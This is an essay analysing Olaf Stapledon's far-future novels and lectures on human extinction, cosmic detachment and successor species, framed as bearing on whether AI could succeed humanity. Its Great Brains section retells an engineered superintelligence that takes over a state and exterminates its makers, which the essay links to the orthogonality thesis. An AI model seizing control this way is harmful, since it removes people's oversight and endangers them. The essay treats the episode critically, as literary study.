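# Olaf Stapledon on human extinction, successor species and cosmic value

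## Who was Stapledon, and how do human species end in his novels?

Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) was a British philosopher and novelist who wrote imaginary histories of the far future. In the best known, *Last and First Men* (1930), eighteen human species follow one another over two billion years, and few of them end peacefully. The narrators of his books regard the death of entire human species with near calm, and sometimes with joy. Stapledon himself, however, gave many speeches on how his own species might avoid destroying itself. How he could hold both attitudes is a question about his philosophy, and it bears on the current debate about whether artificial intelligence could be a worthy successor to humanity.

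Stapledon came from the Wirral peninsula, near Liverpool, and spent most of his life there. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf*, he studied at Balliol College, Oxford, worked without enthusiasm in the family shipping office in Port Said, and took a doctorate in philosophy at Liverpool in 1925. He admitted that he lived "chiefly on dividends and other ill-gotten gains". He served in the First World War as a noncombatant, driving for the Friends' Ambulance Unit, a Quaker-funded service, and received the Croix de Guerre.

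In *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away*, the novelist Matthew De Abaitua quotes a diary entry from July 1918 in which Stapledon recorded with shame that he had left a man for dead in a ditch when the man was only wounded. De Abaitua suggests that the remote viewpoint of the novels was partly a way of keeping such experiences at a distance. This is a guess about motive, but Stapledon said something similar in 1937, when he told H. G. Wells that treating the universe as myth gave him "a sort of emotional stability".

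His first book of philosophy, *A Modern Theory of Ethics*, came out in 1929. The five novels that SF Encyclopedia treats as the core of his fiction followed: *Last and First Men*; *Last Men in London* (1932); *Odd John* (1935), about a group of superhuman mutants; *Star Maker* (1937); and *Sirius* (1944), about a dog with heightened intelligence. He also lectured throughout his adult life, and in a 1948 lecture he explained most clearly what he thought might really happen to humanity.

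### One history, eighteen species

*Last and First Men* has hardly any characters. It is a chronicle narrated by one of the Last Men, the eighteenth and final human species, who live on Neptune and can reach into the minds of the past. He dictates the book to a writer of Einstein's day who thinks he is making it up. To fit two billion years into one volume, the narrator speeds up as he goes. The first six of the sixteen chapters cover the First Men, the species to which the reader belongs, and their few survivors. By the end of the thirteenth, he has covered half the time and eight species, leaving the other half and ten more species for the last three chapters. He warns that disasters seem so frequent partly because of how he tells the story, and that for most of its length man's career was "a great sluggish river".

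The narrator calls all eighteen species "man". The word covers the massive Second Men, who live for nearly two centuries, the bat-winged people of Venus, and the Great Brains, or Fourth Men, huge organic brains housed in towers. When the Ninth Men collapse on Neptune, their descendants turn into grazers, carnivores and porpoise-like swimmers, and for some three hundred million years nothing recognisably human is left. Then a small rabbit-like species from the same stock starts climbing, evolves new fingers and builds wicker villages, and the narrator calls it the Tenth Men. "Man" here means a line of descent together with a certain sort of mind, whatever the body. The death of a species in this book is seldom the end of man, because seventeen of the eighteen leave somebody to continue.

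### How the species end

The First Men destroy themselves by accident, through folly that begins when their rulers bring a planet-wrecking power into a divided society. Long after the fall of a first world state, a new civilisation centred on Patagonia rediscovers how to get energy by annihilating matter. Its people have split into a clever hereditary caste and a mass of well-fed, listless workers whom the caste treats like children. The rulers use the new power to dig dangerously deep mines, and then to kill the miners who riot. During a petty dispute over whether miners may teach their trade to their sons, rebels seize a power unit, meddle with it and set off an explosion that spreads through deposits of the same element along the Andes and the Rockies and on into Asia, Europe and Africa. Within three months, all but thirty-five of two hundred million people are dead. The survivors, twenty-eight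 men and seven women, were on an exploration ship in the Arctic ice. The Second Men descend from some of them, about ten million years later.

The Second Men deliberately destroy themselves to kill invading Martians, who are clouds of microscopic units that can join into a single mind. The Martians raid the Earth for fifty thousand years and then settle on it. For a long time neither side realizes that the other is intelligent. Humans wonder whether the clouds are swarms of bacteria, and the Martians take humans for cattle. After some three hundred thousand more years, a human bacteriologist breeds a germ that will kill the invaders "but at the cost of annihilating also the human race". Nobody debates whether to use it, and the whole population applauds. The germ kills the Martians, but a few resistant people in the tropics survive. Their descendants live in a kind of waking sleep for thirty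 million years before the Third Men evolve from them.

Other species make their own replacements. Of the seventeen successor species (kinds of being that take humanity's place), eight are designed. The earliest case is violent: the Third Men grow the Great Brains, who nearly exterminate them, and the Great Brains then design the Fifth Men, who later destroy the Brains. On Neptune the process is gentler. The Fifteenth Men design the Sixteenth as their own replacement. The Sixteenth, stuck on problems that they think no isolated brain can solve, work for a hundred million years on a species whose minds can fuse. This species, the Seventeenth, proves subtly flawed and produces the Eighteenth within a few hundred thousand years. The narrator does not say how the makers died, and writes only that the Seventeenth "gave place" to the next species.

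The Seventh Men die because they have lost the only life they want. The Sixth Men designed these small, cheerful, bat-winged people for the skies of Venus. In the air they delight in everything that happens, even their own fatal accidents, but if they are kept too long on the ground they pine and die. Their society lasts for nearly a hundred million years, until a marine salt that their bodies need begins to run out and more and more of their infants cannot fly. The fliers had customarily killed such infants, but now they spare the most promising and set them to study biology, hoping for a cure. Shut out of the one experience that everyone around them prizes, the flightless people turn to industry, take power, put the fliers to work on the ground, and finally order the mutilation or death of every winged infant. After a failed revolt, about a million fliers gather on a barren island, where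 their leaders tell them to die rather than live under contemptuous masters. They wail at the news while on the ground, but once in the air they fly gladly, couple by couple, into the smoke of a volcano. The narrator clearly admires this, but he also reports that before the flight to the island, mothers or next of kin had smothered the babies too young to make the journey.

The cause of the Eighth Men's extinction is astronomical. They are a race of engineers who see signs that the sun is about to shrink and cool, so they prepare to move to Mercury. Then their astronomers find a dark cloud of gas on course to strike the sun, and the collision will make the sun swell instead. Only Neptune offers much hope, but the Eighth Men cannot bear its gravity or the pressure of its air. They design a dwarf species that can, send it there, and go back to Venus to wait for the end.

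Several of the other species get only a few lines in the book. The full sequence runs like this:

| Species | How it ends | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| First | Miners set off a planet-wide explosion | Second, by evolution |
| Second | Releases a germ that kills Martians and humans alike | Third, by evolution |
| Third | The Great Brains' slave army kills nearly all | Fourth, which the Third had designed |
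| Fourth (Great Brains) | Dies in a war with its own creation | Fifth, by design |
| Fifth | Flees a falling moon to Venus and degenerates there | Sixth, by evolution |
| Sixth | The narrator does not say | Seventh, by design |
| Seventh | Mass suicide | Eighth, the work of the fliers' flightless offspring |
| Eighth | A gas cloud hits the sun | Ninth, by design |
| Ninth | Too frail for Neptune; its descendants become beasts | Tenth, by evolution |
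| Tenth | A microbe | Several primitive species |
| Eleventh to Thirteenth | Stronger rivals, hereditary decay | Fourteenth, by evolution |
| Fourteenth | Rises and falls for 300 million years | Fifteenth, by evolution |
| Fifteenth to Seventeenth | Each designs its own successor | Sixteenth to Eighteenth |
| Eighteenth (Last Men) | A disorder spreading from a nearby star infects the sun | Nobody, unless the seeds of life they scatter take root |

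The causes of extinction overlap. The moon drives the Fifth Men off the Earth, but heat, two plagues and a collapse of confidence end the species on Venus. Even the accidents may not be entirely accidental. The narrator hints at a link between a planet's gravitation and the cultural development of its people, and he allows that "unwise tamperings" by intelligent beings may have started the stellar disorder that dooms his own species. This affects how to judge the narration's calm tone, since being calm about a dying sun is different from being calm about an explosion that sensible people could have prevented.

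Seven years later, in *Star Maker* (1937), Stapledon reduced the whole history to a paragraph. The narrator is an Englishman whose mind leaves his body on a hillside, joins with other minds and watches the life of the galaxy from outside. Man's two billion years, including the Martians, Venus and Neptune, take up five sentences and end "like a moth in a flame". The narrator calls the story "an unimportant, a seemingly barren and negligible effort". The literary scholar Gerry Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, notes that Stapledon doesn't mention the Last Men's seeds here, and he thinks Stapledon has ruled out any descendants of man among the galaxy's other peoples. But Stapledon places humanlike races both before and after man and doesn't explain where the later ones came from, so some could be man's descendants.

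### The author and his narrators

Stapledon took some trouble to keep readers from taking these verdicts as his own. *Last and First Men* has two openings. The first is a preface, signed with his initials and dated July 1930, in which he calls the book "an essay in myth creation". By a true myth he means a story that expresses the highest admirations of a culture, perhaps tragically. He has imagined "for aesthetic purposes" that the human race will destroy itself. "May this not happen!" he adds, and he hopes that the League of Nations, or some more cosmopolitan authority, will win through in time. He ends by reminding the reader that the "I" of the following pages is not the actual writer. The second opening is in the voice of that "I", the man from Neptune, who says that "the story is true", although the writer believes he is inventing a fiction.

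Canavan gives the second opening considerable weight because, if the chronicle is true, nothing anyone does now can change it, and the preface's prayer is useless. He adds that Stapledon later reproached himself for failing to foresee the rise of fascism, so the book mattered to him as a forecast more than the preface implies. But Stapledon's self-reproach for missing a danger suggests he was no fatalist. The narrator is not consistently fatalistic either. He says of the wars that ruin twentieth-century Europe that "a little less bad luck or a fraction more of vision and self-control" might have averted the long darkness that followed.

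Still, Stapledon shared his narrators' wish to see humanity from very far off. In the same preface he asks his readers to make room for the thought that the whole human enterprise may be "a minor and unsuccessful episode in a vaster drama". In the preface to *Star Maker*, again in his own voice, he ranks detachment, the ability to look at the fate of oneself or one's species without bias in its favour, "among the most valuable human capacities". But writing in March 1937, with fascism spreading, he said that the experience of detachment was "a mere sham and a snare" if it did not also produce "the resolute will to serve our waking humanity".

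### Three futures

By 1948 the Patagonians' power to wreck the planet seemed less fanciful. In *Interplanetary Man?*, a lecture to the spaceflight enthusiasts of the British Interplanetary Society, Stapledon (1948) told his audience that they were the first generation of the atomic age and might be the last human generation. He saw three possible futures. The first was "actual and speedy annihilation". The second was a worldwide totalitarian "ant-state", run on atomic power, that would reduce every individual to a robot. In the third, people would use science wisely, and everyone, of whatever colour, would have the chance to develop whatever capacity they had for a fully human life. The second future matters as much as the first for understanding Stapledon, because he counted it as a failure even though the species would survive.

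Stapledon did not think the outcome was settled. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had suggested that, perhaps by a law of nature, any species that gains atomic power before it unites its world must destroy itself. Stapledon amended this to any species that gains atomic power before it "disciplines itself to the true values". The good future needed only "a modicum of wisdom", and in his view the only obstacles were human ignorance, stupidity and ill will. He thought there was an enormous amount to gain, since the Earth should stay habitable for another two billion years, or some eighty million generations. In the discussion, a chemist complained of loose talk about atomic extinction and pointed out that the world's population grew every day by as many people as the Nagasaki bomb had killed. Stapledon replied that the heavy elements were only a beginning, and that people might later release energy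 from the lighter ones, as the stars do.

Stapledon's papers at Liverpool include lectures from across his adult life in which, Canavan found, he warned that "humanity must unite or perish" and called for disarmament and a world federation. In a note for a talk on world citizenship, however, Stapledon wrote that people must rediscover a high purpose in life, and that the alternative was "suicide of the species (and good riddance!)". Canavan sees real misanthropy in this, a doubt about whether human beings can change at all. The misanthropy is worth taking seriously, but the remark is a bitter aside in a speech that urged people to choose the other course. Although his narrators speak of accepting the end of a species, Stapledon wanted humanity to avoid extinction and kept telling audiences that it could.

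## How can extinction be both tragic and bearable?

The narrator of *Last and First Men* makes his case for accepting extinction in the final two chapters, when his own species is about to die. The Last Men have more to lose than anyone before them. There are a million million of them, and they live an average of nearly a quarter of a million years. Some twenty thousand worlds in the galaxy have produced life, and a few score of those reached or passed the level of the First Men, but only man is left. Even so, the narrator says his people face the end "with laughter in our hearts, and peace".

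### The Last Men's argument

In the chapter *The Last Men*, Stapledon says that the goal of all living is "that the cosmos may be known, and admired", and that minds should add new beauties to it. He calls living in this way, with true awareness, fitting feeling and creative action, "the spirit". The goal doesn't include the survival of any particular species, although somebody has to be alive to pursue it.

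The narrator next insists that events really do pass, but that each also has "eternal being", meaning that once it has happened, it remains part of reality for ever. This is close to what philosophers now call eternalism, the view that past, present and future events are equally real. He also thinks that time runs in a circle, but only once round, so nothing happens a second time. He therefore does not offer the consolation that man will live again.

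Extinction therefore can't undo anything the Last Men have achieved. Their community, the narrator says, "has also indestructible being". They lose only the future, but the end is tragic because that future held so much. They had planned to steer Neptune closer to the shrinking sun, then to live by annihilating matter, and eventually to drive the planet to a younger star and settle the galaxy. They had even hoped that man might be the germ of a mind that would one day take in the whole cosmos. The end is bearable because the history of the universe, as the narrator sees it, is like a piece of music, which we judge by its whole form and not just its final moment.

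The argument is fairly strong on its narrow point, since nobody needs an exotic theory of time to agree that a good life stays a good life after the person dies. The narrator's deeper claim, that an event can both pass away and exist eternally, is weaker because it rests on a memory of having once been convinced. He admits that the Last Men, as individuals, can't see how this is possible and accept it as "a fiction needed for the rationalizing of our experience". They see that it is true only when they form the racial mind, a single consciousness that all the Last Men can briefly share by telepathy. The first time, this lasted for one orbit of Neptune's moon, and afterwards nobody could clearly remember what they had understood. They remembered great beauty, and also "an abyss of evil" which had somehow seemed acceptable but which they could no longer bear to imagine.

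### Suffering is permanent too

The narrator recognises that if joy has eternal being, so does pain. He thinks of the countless animals that lived and died in dim misery, the obsessed Martians, the Venerians whom humans murdered, and all the earlier human species. For most members of those species, "thwarting has outweighed fulfilment". The Last Men can face their own end calmly because they have seen the beauty of the cosmos, a comfort the others did not have.

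His one hope for them is that a mind embracing the whole cosmos will someday awake, even for a moment. It would include every creature that has ever lived, and each of them would then have bliss eternally, "though unknown to itself in its own temporal mode". If no such mind awakes, then "eternally the martyred spirits are martyred only, and not blest". He doesn't know which is true, but even the hopeful answer is poor comfort. A child who dies in pain, and never learns of the bliss that a later mind enjoys on her behalf, has had only the pain. The cosmic mind may be richer for understanding her, but it is hard to see how this benefits her.

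The Last Men still dread as individuals that this awakening will never come, but they lose that fear when they think as the racial mind, and look "with piety even" on the defeat of the whole cosmic enterprise. By then the narrator is describing a state of mind in which any outcome would be acceptable, and is no longer making an argument.

The part of the doctrine about eternal being gives people no reason to let an avoidable extinction happen. It guarantees the value of what a civilization has already achieved whether the civilization dies now or survives, so the choice depends on whether what it would go on to achieve is worth having. It might not be. Stapledon, for example, thought the robotic "ant-state" of his 1948 lecture a failure. If anything, permanence makes the choice more important, because a good future that never happens is missing for ever.

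The Last Men's way of admiring their fate is more dangerous. They learn to see the story of man as a finished play, and they admire its early, tragic ending as much as the promise it leaves unfulfilled. The narrator praises an ecstasy that greets reality as it is and "would not change one jot of it". Somebody who always felt that way would have no motive to prevent anything. The narrator acknowledges "the subversiveness of this experience", and says that as individuals his people can't reconcile their loyalty to man's striving with their own aloofness. In the book's first chapter, he traces the problem back to the First Men, who discovered an admiration for fate in Greek tragedy, Hebrew worship of divine law and Indian resignation. This admiration conflicted with their loyalty to life, and for them the conflict "proved insoluble".

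### Thirty thousand years' notice

In the final chapter, *The Last of Man*, the Last Men's astronomers work out that the sun will catch the nearby star's disorder, and that life anywhere around the sun will probably be impossible within thirty thousand years. That is about an eighth of an average Last Man's life, so most of those who hear the news are learning how they themselves will die.

Outwardly the Last Men are serene, but "inwardly every mind was in turmoil". They stop having children. After a time they come to see their fate as beautiful, and suppose that all they can do is live as well as possible and die nobly. Then the racial mind wakes again for a whole Neptunian year, and they emerge from this trance with two tasks.

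The Last Men have two jobs. One is to scatter the seeds of a new humanity among the stars. They plan to build particles that travel on the sun's radiation, combine into spores and, on a suitable world, grow into simple organisms with a built-in tendency to evolve towards intelligence. The chance of success is tiny, and even if the plan worked, nothing of human culture would survive, since "today's wisdom must vanish". The other job is to know and love every past human mind they can enter, including the worst. The narrator sees each such love as a new and beautiful thing in the cosmos. It is also the most the Last Men can do for the martyred dead, whom they can at least understand and sometimes help with a hint.

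The Last Men hate the seeding. They are artists and philosophers, and would much rather spend their remaining time on their culture than on thousands of years of physics and factory work. They have become so good at what the narrator calls "ecstatic fatalism" that they have to visit the minds of their ancestors to relearn how to fight for life. This lets them keep their inner peace and still "struggle as though we cared only for victory". Stapledon's answer is that one can accept fate and resist it at once, but by different means, since the Last Men get their peace from the cosmic view and their fighting spirit from people who never had that view.

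The epilogue, set twenty thousand years later, is much harsher. The sun blinds anyone who looks at it. Tumours have reduced the southern people to a remnant, and nobody has heard from the north for some time. Fewer than twenty of the several hundred stations built to launch the seed have ever worked. Radiation has damaged the Last Men's brains, and they have lost the racial mind and most of their telepathy and self-control. They envy and murder one another. They killed the insane until they realized that, by their old standards, they were all insane. Two nations are preparing to fight the world government.

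Their serenity has gone as well, and the narrator now finds it "not only impossible but inconceivable". He asks how there can be any beauty in man's being "roasted alive like a trapped mouse". He can find no rational defence of the seeding, since any new humanity would also die eventually. He isn't sure that his people were wiser when they planned it. They continue the work anyway, and some have formed a Brotherhood of the Condemned, sworn to comfort the distressed, finish the seeding and "keep the spirit bright until the end".

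The collapse doesn't refute the claim about past value. If the Last Men's civilization was good, it was good whether or not a man with radiation sickness can still feel it. But the collapse shows that their calm depended on healthy nerves, as the narrator says. It also gives us much less reason to trust the racial mind's judgment, because if brain damage can make despair feel true, a specially designed brain can perhaps do the same for acceptance.

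The book closes with a speech by the youngest of the Last Men. He begins with the old belief that the Whole is great, terrible and beautiful, and that the best thing for man is that the Whole should use him. Then he doubts it. "Is the beauty of the Whole really enhanced by our agony?" he asks, and he wonders whether the Whole is beautiful at all, and what beauty is. Man can never be sure that he has heard the music of the spheres, or that there is any to hear. The youngest man keeps a smaller claim, that "Man himself, at the very least, is music". He says it is very good to have been man, and that they can go forward thankful for the past and for their own courage. This version of the doctrine relies on neither the racial mind nor any promise about the universe, and it is the one most worth defending. But he says nothing about those who would not agree that it was good to have been man.

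### The creator in *Star Maker*

In *Star Maker*, Stapledon imagines what the Last Men could only hope for. The Englishman on the hillside merges with so many other minds that he becomes the mind of the cosmos and meets its maker. He expects love but finds something like an artist looking over a finished work, pleased with it, aware of its flaws and already eager to start another. He cries out that the creature is nobler than the creator, because the creature loves. Then he is ashamed, and decides that a creator's virtue is to create and a creature's is to love and worship. He says it is "infinitely more than enough to have been used", much as the youngest of the Last Men says at first.

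In a dream the narrator sees the Star Maker's series of universes, up to the last and most perfect. Some beings in that last universe are as great as he is, yet they suffer without the vision that would console them. He protests that no glory could redeem such agony. He also remembers that, as the cosmic mind, he had watched the sorrows of his own "little members" with equanimity and thought them a small sacrifice for his own lucidity. He objects only now, when the victims are his equals. This admission is damaging because it suggests that those who benefit from suffering find it easy to be calm about it.

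The narrator sees that every agony in the perfect universe adds to the clarity of the whole, and says that to him "this was nothing". He longs to go home and stand beside his own half-animal kind against the "tyrant" who made them. Then a second vision overwhelms him. The eternal spirit understands every life completely and with full sympathy, but "Love was not absolute; contemplation was." It even takes a cruel delight in horrors. "And yet I worshipped!" the narrator says, but he gives no reason that answers his protest. Although a cosmic mind has awakened, the martyred spirits are no better off, and the only change is that somebody has seen them.

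The narrator doubts the vision as soon as he wakes. He thinks it may be false in every detail but perhaps true "in temper". He is sure of his marriage, which he calls the "solid ground of existence". Looking out over a Europe preparing for war, he finds two lights to guide him, the small community of his marriage and the cold light of the stars. He finds it strange that in the starlight the human crisis "does not lose but gains significance". He presents this as an observation and doesn't claim he can prove it.

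### Stapledon's own ethics

Speaking for himself in *A Modern Theory of Ethics*, Stapledon (1929) is more detached. He thinks the question of whether the universe is on our side gets more attention than it deserves. If the question is about the physical world, he says, nature is our intellectual and moral inferior and "must simply be brought to heel". If it is about the whole of being, we can't say, because "none but a universally informed mind is entitled to judge the universe". He remarks that we think much of what Queen Victoria thought very bad is very good, even though her outlook was far closer to ours than ours is to a view of the whole.

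This distinction makes better sense of the two attitudes than the Last Men do. A dying sun or a plague belongs to nature, and people should fight it as hard as they can. Reverence is for the whole, which nobody is in a position to condemn or praise. The Last Men's certainty that the cosmos is "very beautiful" therefore goes beyond what Stapledon's ethics allows, whereas the youngest man's doubts fit it well.

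In the same chapter he approves, up to a point, of people who have given up hope in the universe and aim only to face it fearlessly. Pessimism may be mistaken, he says, but it is "a wholesome error", and heartfelt acceptance of it may be the only way to a finer optimism. He thought the most memorable thing about his own age was that people stayed loyal to causes after losing their illusions, and the Brotherhood of the Condemned are an extreme example of that loyalty.

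By 1934 Stapledon's own view was closer to that of his narrators. In notes for a speech that year, which Canavan found in the Liverpool archive, he wrote that "it should not grieve us" if life in the universe must one day end. He wanted the cosmic drama to be enjoyed, appreciated and completed "by some one: God? Man? Another?" He was speaking of an end nobody could prevent, and in the same decade he was lecturing on disarmament.

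### Critics of the detachment

H. G. Wells thought the whole project was a mistake. In a June 1937 letter to Stapledon, which Canavan quotes, he wrote that Stapledon was "still trying to get a formula for the whole universe", and added, "I gave up trying to swallow the Whole years ago". Stapledon, reviewing one of Wells's novels, complained that Wells's explanations gave him "a restless expectation of a something more which is never forthcoming". Wells's objection is a good one against the racial mind and the Star Maker, but it hardly applies to the youngest man's final position, which needs no formula for the universe.

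Canavan himself thinks that the jump from the epilogue's hopelessness to the youngest man's speech looks "more like denial than proper psychological acceptance", and that the book expresses both a wish to love a cruel universe and a prayer for a way out of it. By the end of *Star Maker*, he says, stoicism has given way to "something more like clinical depression". He points to an early page of notes, probably for that novel, which Stapledon headed "How [to] face it all?" and otherwise left blank.

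Denial seems the wrong word for the speech, because the youngest man admits that his species is finished, that it was small and ignorant, and that its suffering may have served nothing. He can consistently accept death and still hope that something will survive, as many dying people do. The blank page shows only that Stapledon had not yet written his answer. Canavan is more persuasive about the later books, in which Stapledon kept returning to the problem as though he hadn't solved it. In *A Man Divided* (1950), his last novel, a character declares that mankind has been "infinitely worth while" even if it destroys itself, and then immediately insists that man can't be the only vessel of the spirit. The two statements are compatible, but the quick move from one to the other suggests that the first didn't quite satisfy Stapledon.

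Other critics have mostly argued over whether the detachment is cold. In *Undertaking Stapledon*, Philmus (1984) reviewed three books about him. Leslie Fiedler, the most hostile of the three, saw an "ecstatic acceptance of All" in the novels and attributed much of it to a disordered mind. Philmus thought this diagnosis almost groundless. Patrick McCarthy treated detachment as a moral achievement, the ability to see beyond one's private and local concerns. John Kinnaird took the youngest man to stand for the hope and courage of everyone who had ever lived. Philmus sided mainly with McCarthy, but he thought that Stapledon inspires admiration rather than love, perhaps because his vision demands an "enforced emotional disengagement". That is a fair description of the Star Maker, but it doesn't fit the last pages of either novel.

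Christian readers have had a more serious worry, that Stapledon worships the wrong thing. C. S. Lewis reportedly called the end of *Star Maker* devil worship. William Holt, in Christianity Today's *Olaf Stapledon, Neglected Titan*, was milder. He found an "extremely remote and forbidding deism", but also a brilliant mind looking for spiritual consolation in a universe where God has not spoken. A 1986 essay in the magazine Chronicles defends Stapledon's attitude as "agnostic piety", a determination to bless what exists even when doing so almost freezes the heart. The essay compares the Star Maker with the angels in Lewis's novel *Perelandra*, whose love is so unlike ours that one could mistake it for ferocity. The comparison is limited, because Lewis's angels do love, and the Star Maker ranks love below contemplation. The essay still concedes to these critics that Stapledon's stories suggest,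 perhaps without his realizing it, that "contemplative ardor may spill over into diabolism".

Robert Crossley, Stapledon's biographer, also has reservations about the vision. Canavan reports that Crossley sees the Star Maker as "a failed artist, eternally discontent with his work", and perhaps as a portrait of Stapledon's own sense of failure. But Crossley's research provides the best evidence that detachment did not make Stapledon indifferent to living people. Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, which happened while he was writing *Star Maker*, disturbed him so much that he threw himself into campaigning against war and colonial rule and nearly abandoned the book.

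## When did Stapledon think it good for humans to be replaced?

Stapledon went beyond accepting an extinction that nobody could prevent, and said he would prefer another species to his own if it proved better. In notes for a lecture on world citizenship in the late 1940s, which Canavan quotes from the Liverpool archive, he wrote that he was loyal to man "simply because Man is the best thing I know", not because he happened to be human. He also wrote, "If Martians arrive, and prove better than Man, I put them first."

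In the same notes he wished humanity good riddance if it could find no high purpose, so he may have been in a bitter mood. But Canavan connects the remark with Stapledon's opposition to empire, and that seems right. Stapledon was asking people to care about more than Britain, and someone who no longer thinks being his own country is reason enough to favour it has little reason to keep favouring his species. He doesn't say what he would let the Martians do to the rest of us, and putting them first could mean learning from them or dying for them.

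He took a similar position in public. After his 1948 lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, R. A. Smith complained that it was hard to feel any kinship with some of the creatures Stapledon had proposed for the large planets, such as a four-legged human for Jupiter with two or three trunks instead of hands. According to the society's report of the discussion, Stapledon replied that he could accept any life-form, however alien, provided it was oriented to the fundamental values.

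### What a successor would need

Stapledon had explained those values in the lecture by asking what the planets are for. He rejected luxury as a purpose, because people with every pleasure at the press of a button would never grow up and would slowly lose their intelligence. He also rejected power, saying that a species that only wants to leave a big mark on the solar system is no better than a boy who sets fire to a heath. He thought the planets were worth having if they helped people live by the spirit, by which he meant awareness, feeling and action without prejudice in favour of oneself, one's nation "or even the human species".

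Stapledon thought nobody could live like this alone. He gave the example of John, who loves Jane. John knows that Jane is a separate person with needs of her own, accepts her as she is and has been changed by knowing her. Stapledon wanted something of this in all dealings between people, and called the result personality-in-community, a society of very different individuals united by mutual insight and respect.

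A worthy successor would therefore need awareness, fitting feeling, creative action and personality-in-community. These are what Stapledon's "fundamental values" amount to, though he didn't present them as a test. Intelligence is also necessary. He listed it with good eyesight, co-operativeness and skilful hands among the traits that anybody redesigning humans must never endanger, whereas teeth and hair could be lost. But intelligence or power alone would not make a species a worthy successor.

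Passing the test would not give a species the right to replace others. In the lecture, Stapledon recommended a "commonwealth of worlds", in which different human species, each bred for its own planet, would share their different views of the universe. He compared it to a good marriage, where the partners are as unlike as possible but can imagine each other's interests. Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's interplanetary man*, takes greater human and post-human diversity to be one of the main benefits Stapledon saw in colonising space. On this view, a better species is a welcome addition, but the community would be worse off if that species wiped out the others.

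### The Great Brains

*Last and First Men* contains a long example of a successor that fails. The Third Men, who treat the breeding of living things as their highest art, decide to improve human nature but disagree about how. One party argues that man's distinctive gifts are brain and hand, and that machines have already outclassed the hand, so they should breed for brain alone. They could then "safely surrender" to the new creature "the control of all human affairs". The governing caste objects that this creature would be lopsided, and that the breeders should develop man's whole nature. Stapledon's narrator suspects the rulers of fearing for their jobs, but he calls their arguments "cogent". A few governors go ahead with the plan to breed for brain alone in secret.

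The Third Men's first creature to show promise, a brain twelve feet across, goes insane and dies at four. Their first success fills a concrete turret forty feet wide and takes nearly fifty years to reach the level of a bright adolescent. Ten years later he has learned everything the Third Men can teach him. He is intensely curious and likes making things, but he has no fear, anger, sexual feeling or tenderness, and he responds to his servants' devotion with "only cold approval". He solves social problems for amusement, people find his advice good, and in time he is running the state without having had to seize power. He knows exactly what his subjects will put up with, as a good trainer knows his animals.

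After three thousand years, the first Great Brain has about ten thousand more made because he needs colleagues. The Third Men sink into servitude too slowly to notice. When the Brains' research stalls, they decide that a thousand times as many Brains might restart it, and they order the Third Men to work harder and slaughter all useless animals. The Third Men rebel and stop supplying food. The Brains respond with an army of telepathically controlled slaves, and within a few months they have killed all the other Third Men except some specimens kept in cages.

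After winning, the Brains are no closer to understanding the universe. They torture their captives for thousands of years, hoping to discover a better kind of brain. They find that the captives value one another, love and art as clearly and firmly as the Brains value knowledge. They conclude that their own worst weakness is "the limitation of their insight into values", and that it comes from having so little body and so little of the lower brain. They can't repair this in themselves, so they design the Fifth Men, who are to have the full range of human emotion, kept under good control, and an instinctive loyalty to the community of all minds. The narrator compares the Brains to a blind race that studies physics and then invents eyes.

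By Stapledon's standard, the Brains were disastrous successors to the Third Men, and the Fifth Men were a great improvement on the Brains. The narrator calls the Fifth Men the first "to attain true human proportions of body and mind". But the Brains' discovery hardly changes them. They still want only knowledge, which they hope to enjoy "vicariously" through their creatures. When the Fifth Men insist on running their own lives, the Brains cannot understand them and try to tyrannize over them. The war that follows destroys the Brains, decimates the Fifth Men and brings back barbarism. The episode suggests that a mind can learn a great deal about what others value without coming to care about it. This is close to what philosophers of AI call the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

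### The Venerians

The Fifth Men come much closer to Stapledon's ideal, and they commit one of the worst crimes in the book. When the falling moon threatens the Earth, they choose Venus as their new home and start splitting its ocean into hydrogen and oxygen to give themselves air. Then their stations and ships begin to explode. The ocean is inhabited by the Venerians, intelligent creatures about the size and shape of swordfish that live on radioactive matter. They build coral-like cities and have some kind of language. The human explorers learn that the Venerians fight a good deal and make great quantities of things that they then destroy or neglect. The explorers never learn why three Venerians sometimes rise glowing on their tails and tear one another to shreds while an excited crowd whirls around them. All attempts to negotiate fail.

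The Fifth Men realize that they are doing to the Venerians what the Martians once did to humanity. They carry on because humanity will die if it does not migrate. The Venerians also seem definitely inferior in mental range, and although they might be superior in some way that humans can't detect, the same could be said of jellyfish. Besides, they are already doomed, because their radioactive food is running out. The humans hope at first to share the planet. But the Venerians keep attacking, and the new oxygen dissolves in the sea and slowly burns their tissues. When it becomes clear that this will kill them all within a few thousand years, the Fifth Men build submarines and exterminate them, to "put them out of their misery".

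Only the first of these reasons, self-preservation, has much force, and the Venerians could plead it just as well. The comparison with jellyfish fails because the Venerians built cities, and failing to understand their rituals is poor evidence that they had small minds. Their eventual doom doesn't justify killing them either, since every species in the book is doomed sooner or later, including the humans. Nor does their misery, because the humans were causing it and would not stop.

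After the Fifth Men slaughter the Venerians, they sometimes judge the act "terrible, but right" and at other times feel guilt and disgust at being human. Stapledon's narrator leans towards the first mood. He says that the killers acted "rather in love", because they had learned to admire the Venerians as they hunted them, and that this mood made the species spiritually more sensitive. He calls the guilt "unreasoning", but it lasts, and it contributes to the loss of confidence that helps to ruin the species on Venus. Near the end of the book, when the narrator lists the beings who suffered without any consolation, he describes the Venerians as "murdered for man's sake". He seems to think that the killing was both necessary and murder, and he does not try to reconcile these views.

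Speaking for himself in 1948, Stapledon said that if people found intelligent beings on another planet, they should do their utmost to see things from the others' point of view and co-operate with them. He thought a divided humanity would more probably enslave and destroy them. If they were nearly our equals in culture, he hoped we would not treat them as "we had treated the aborigines". He was condemning ordinary conquest, but he didn't say what to do when only one of two species can survive.

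### Worlds that refuse to kill

In *Star Maker*, Stapledon imagined civilizations that choose to die instead. They are threatened by what the narrator calls mad worlds, planets that each have a single shared mind. These minds are brilliant and devoted, but their desire to spread their culture has become an obsession, and they attack simpler peoples across the galaxy. The narrator and his fellow observers prize mental development above everything, so they are at first prejudiced in favour of the invaders, but their sympathies pass "almost wholly to the natives". The natives are ignorant and quarrelsome, yet they have a balance and a promise that the invaders have lost. This is Stapledon's clearest rejection of the idea that a superior mind has a right to replace an inferior one.

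It also shows how hard his test would be to apply. The mad worlds seem sane and virtuous to themselves, and at first they treat strangers with sympathy and good manners. The narrator admits that he was sometimes "almost persuaded" by them. If Martians who seemed better than humans arrived, anyone who wanted to put them first would have to be sure that they really were better.

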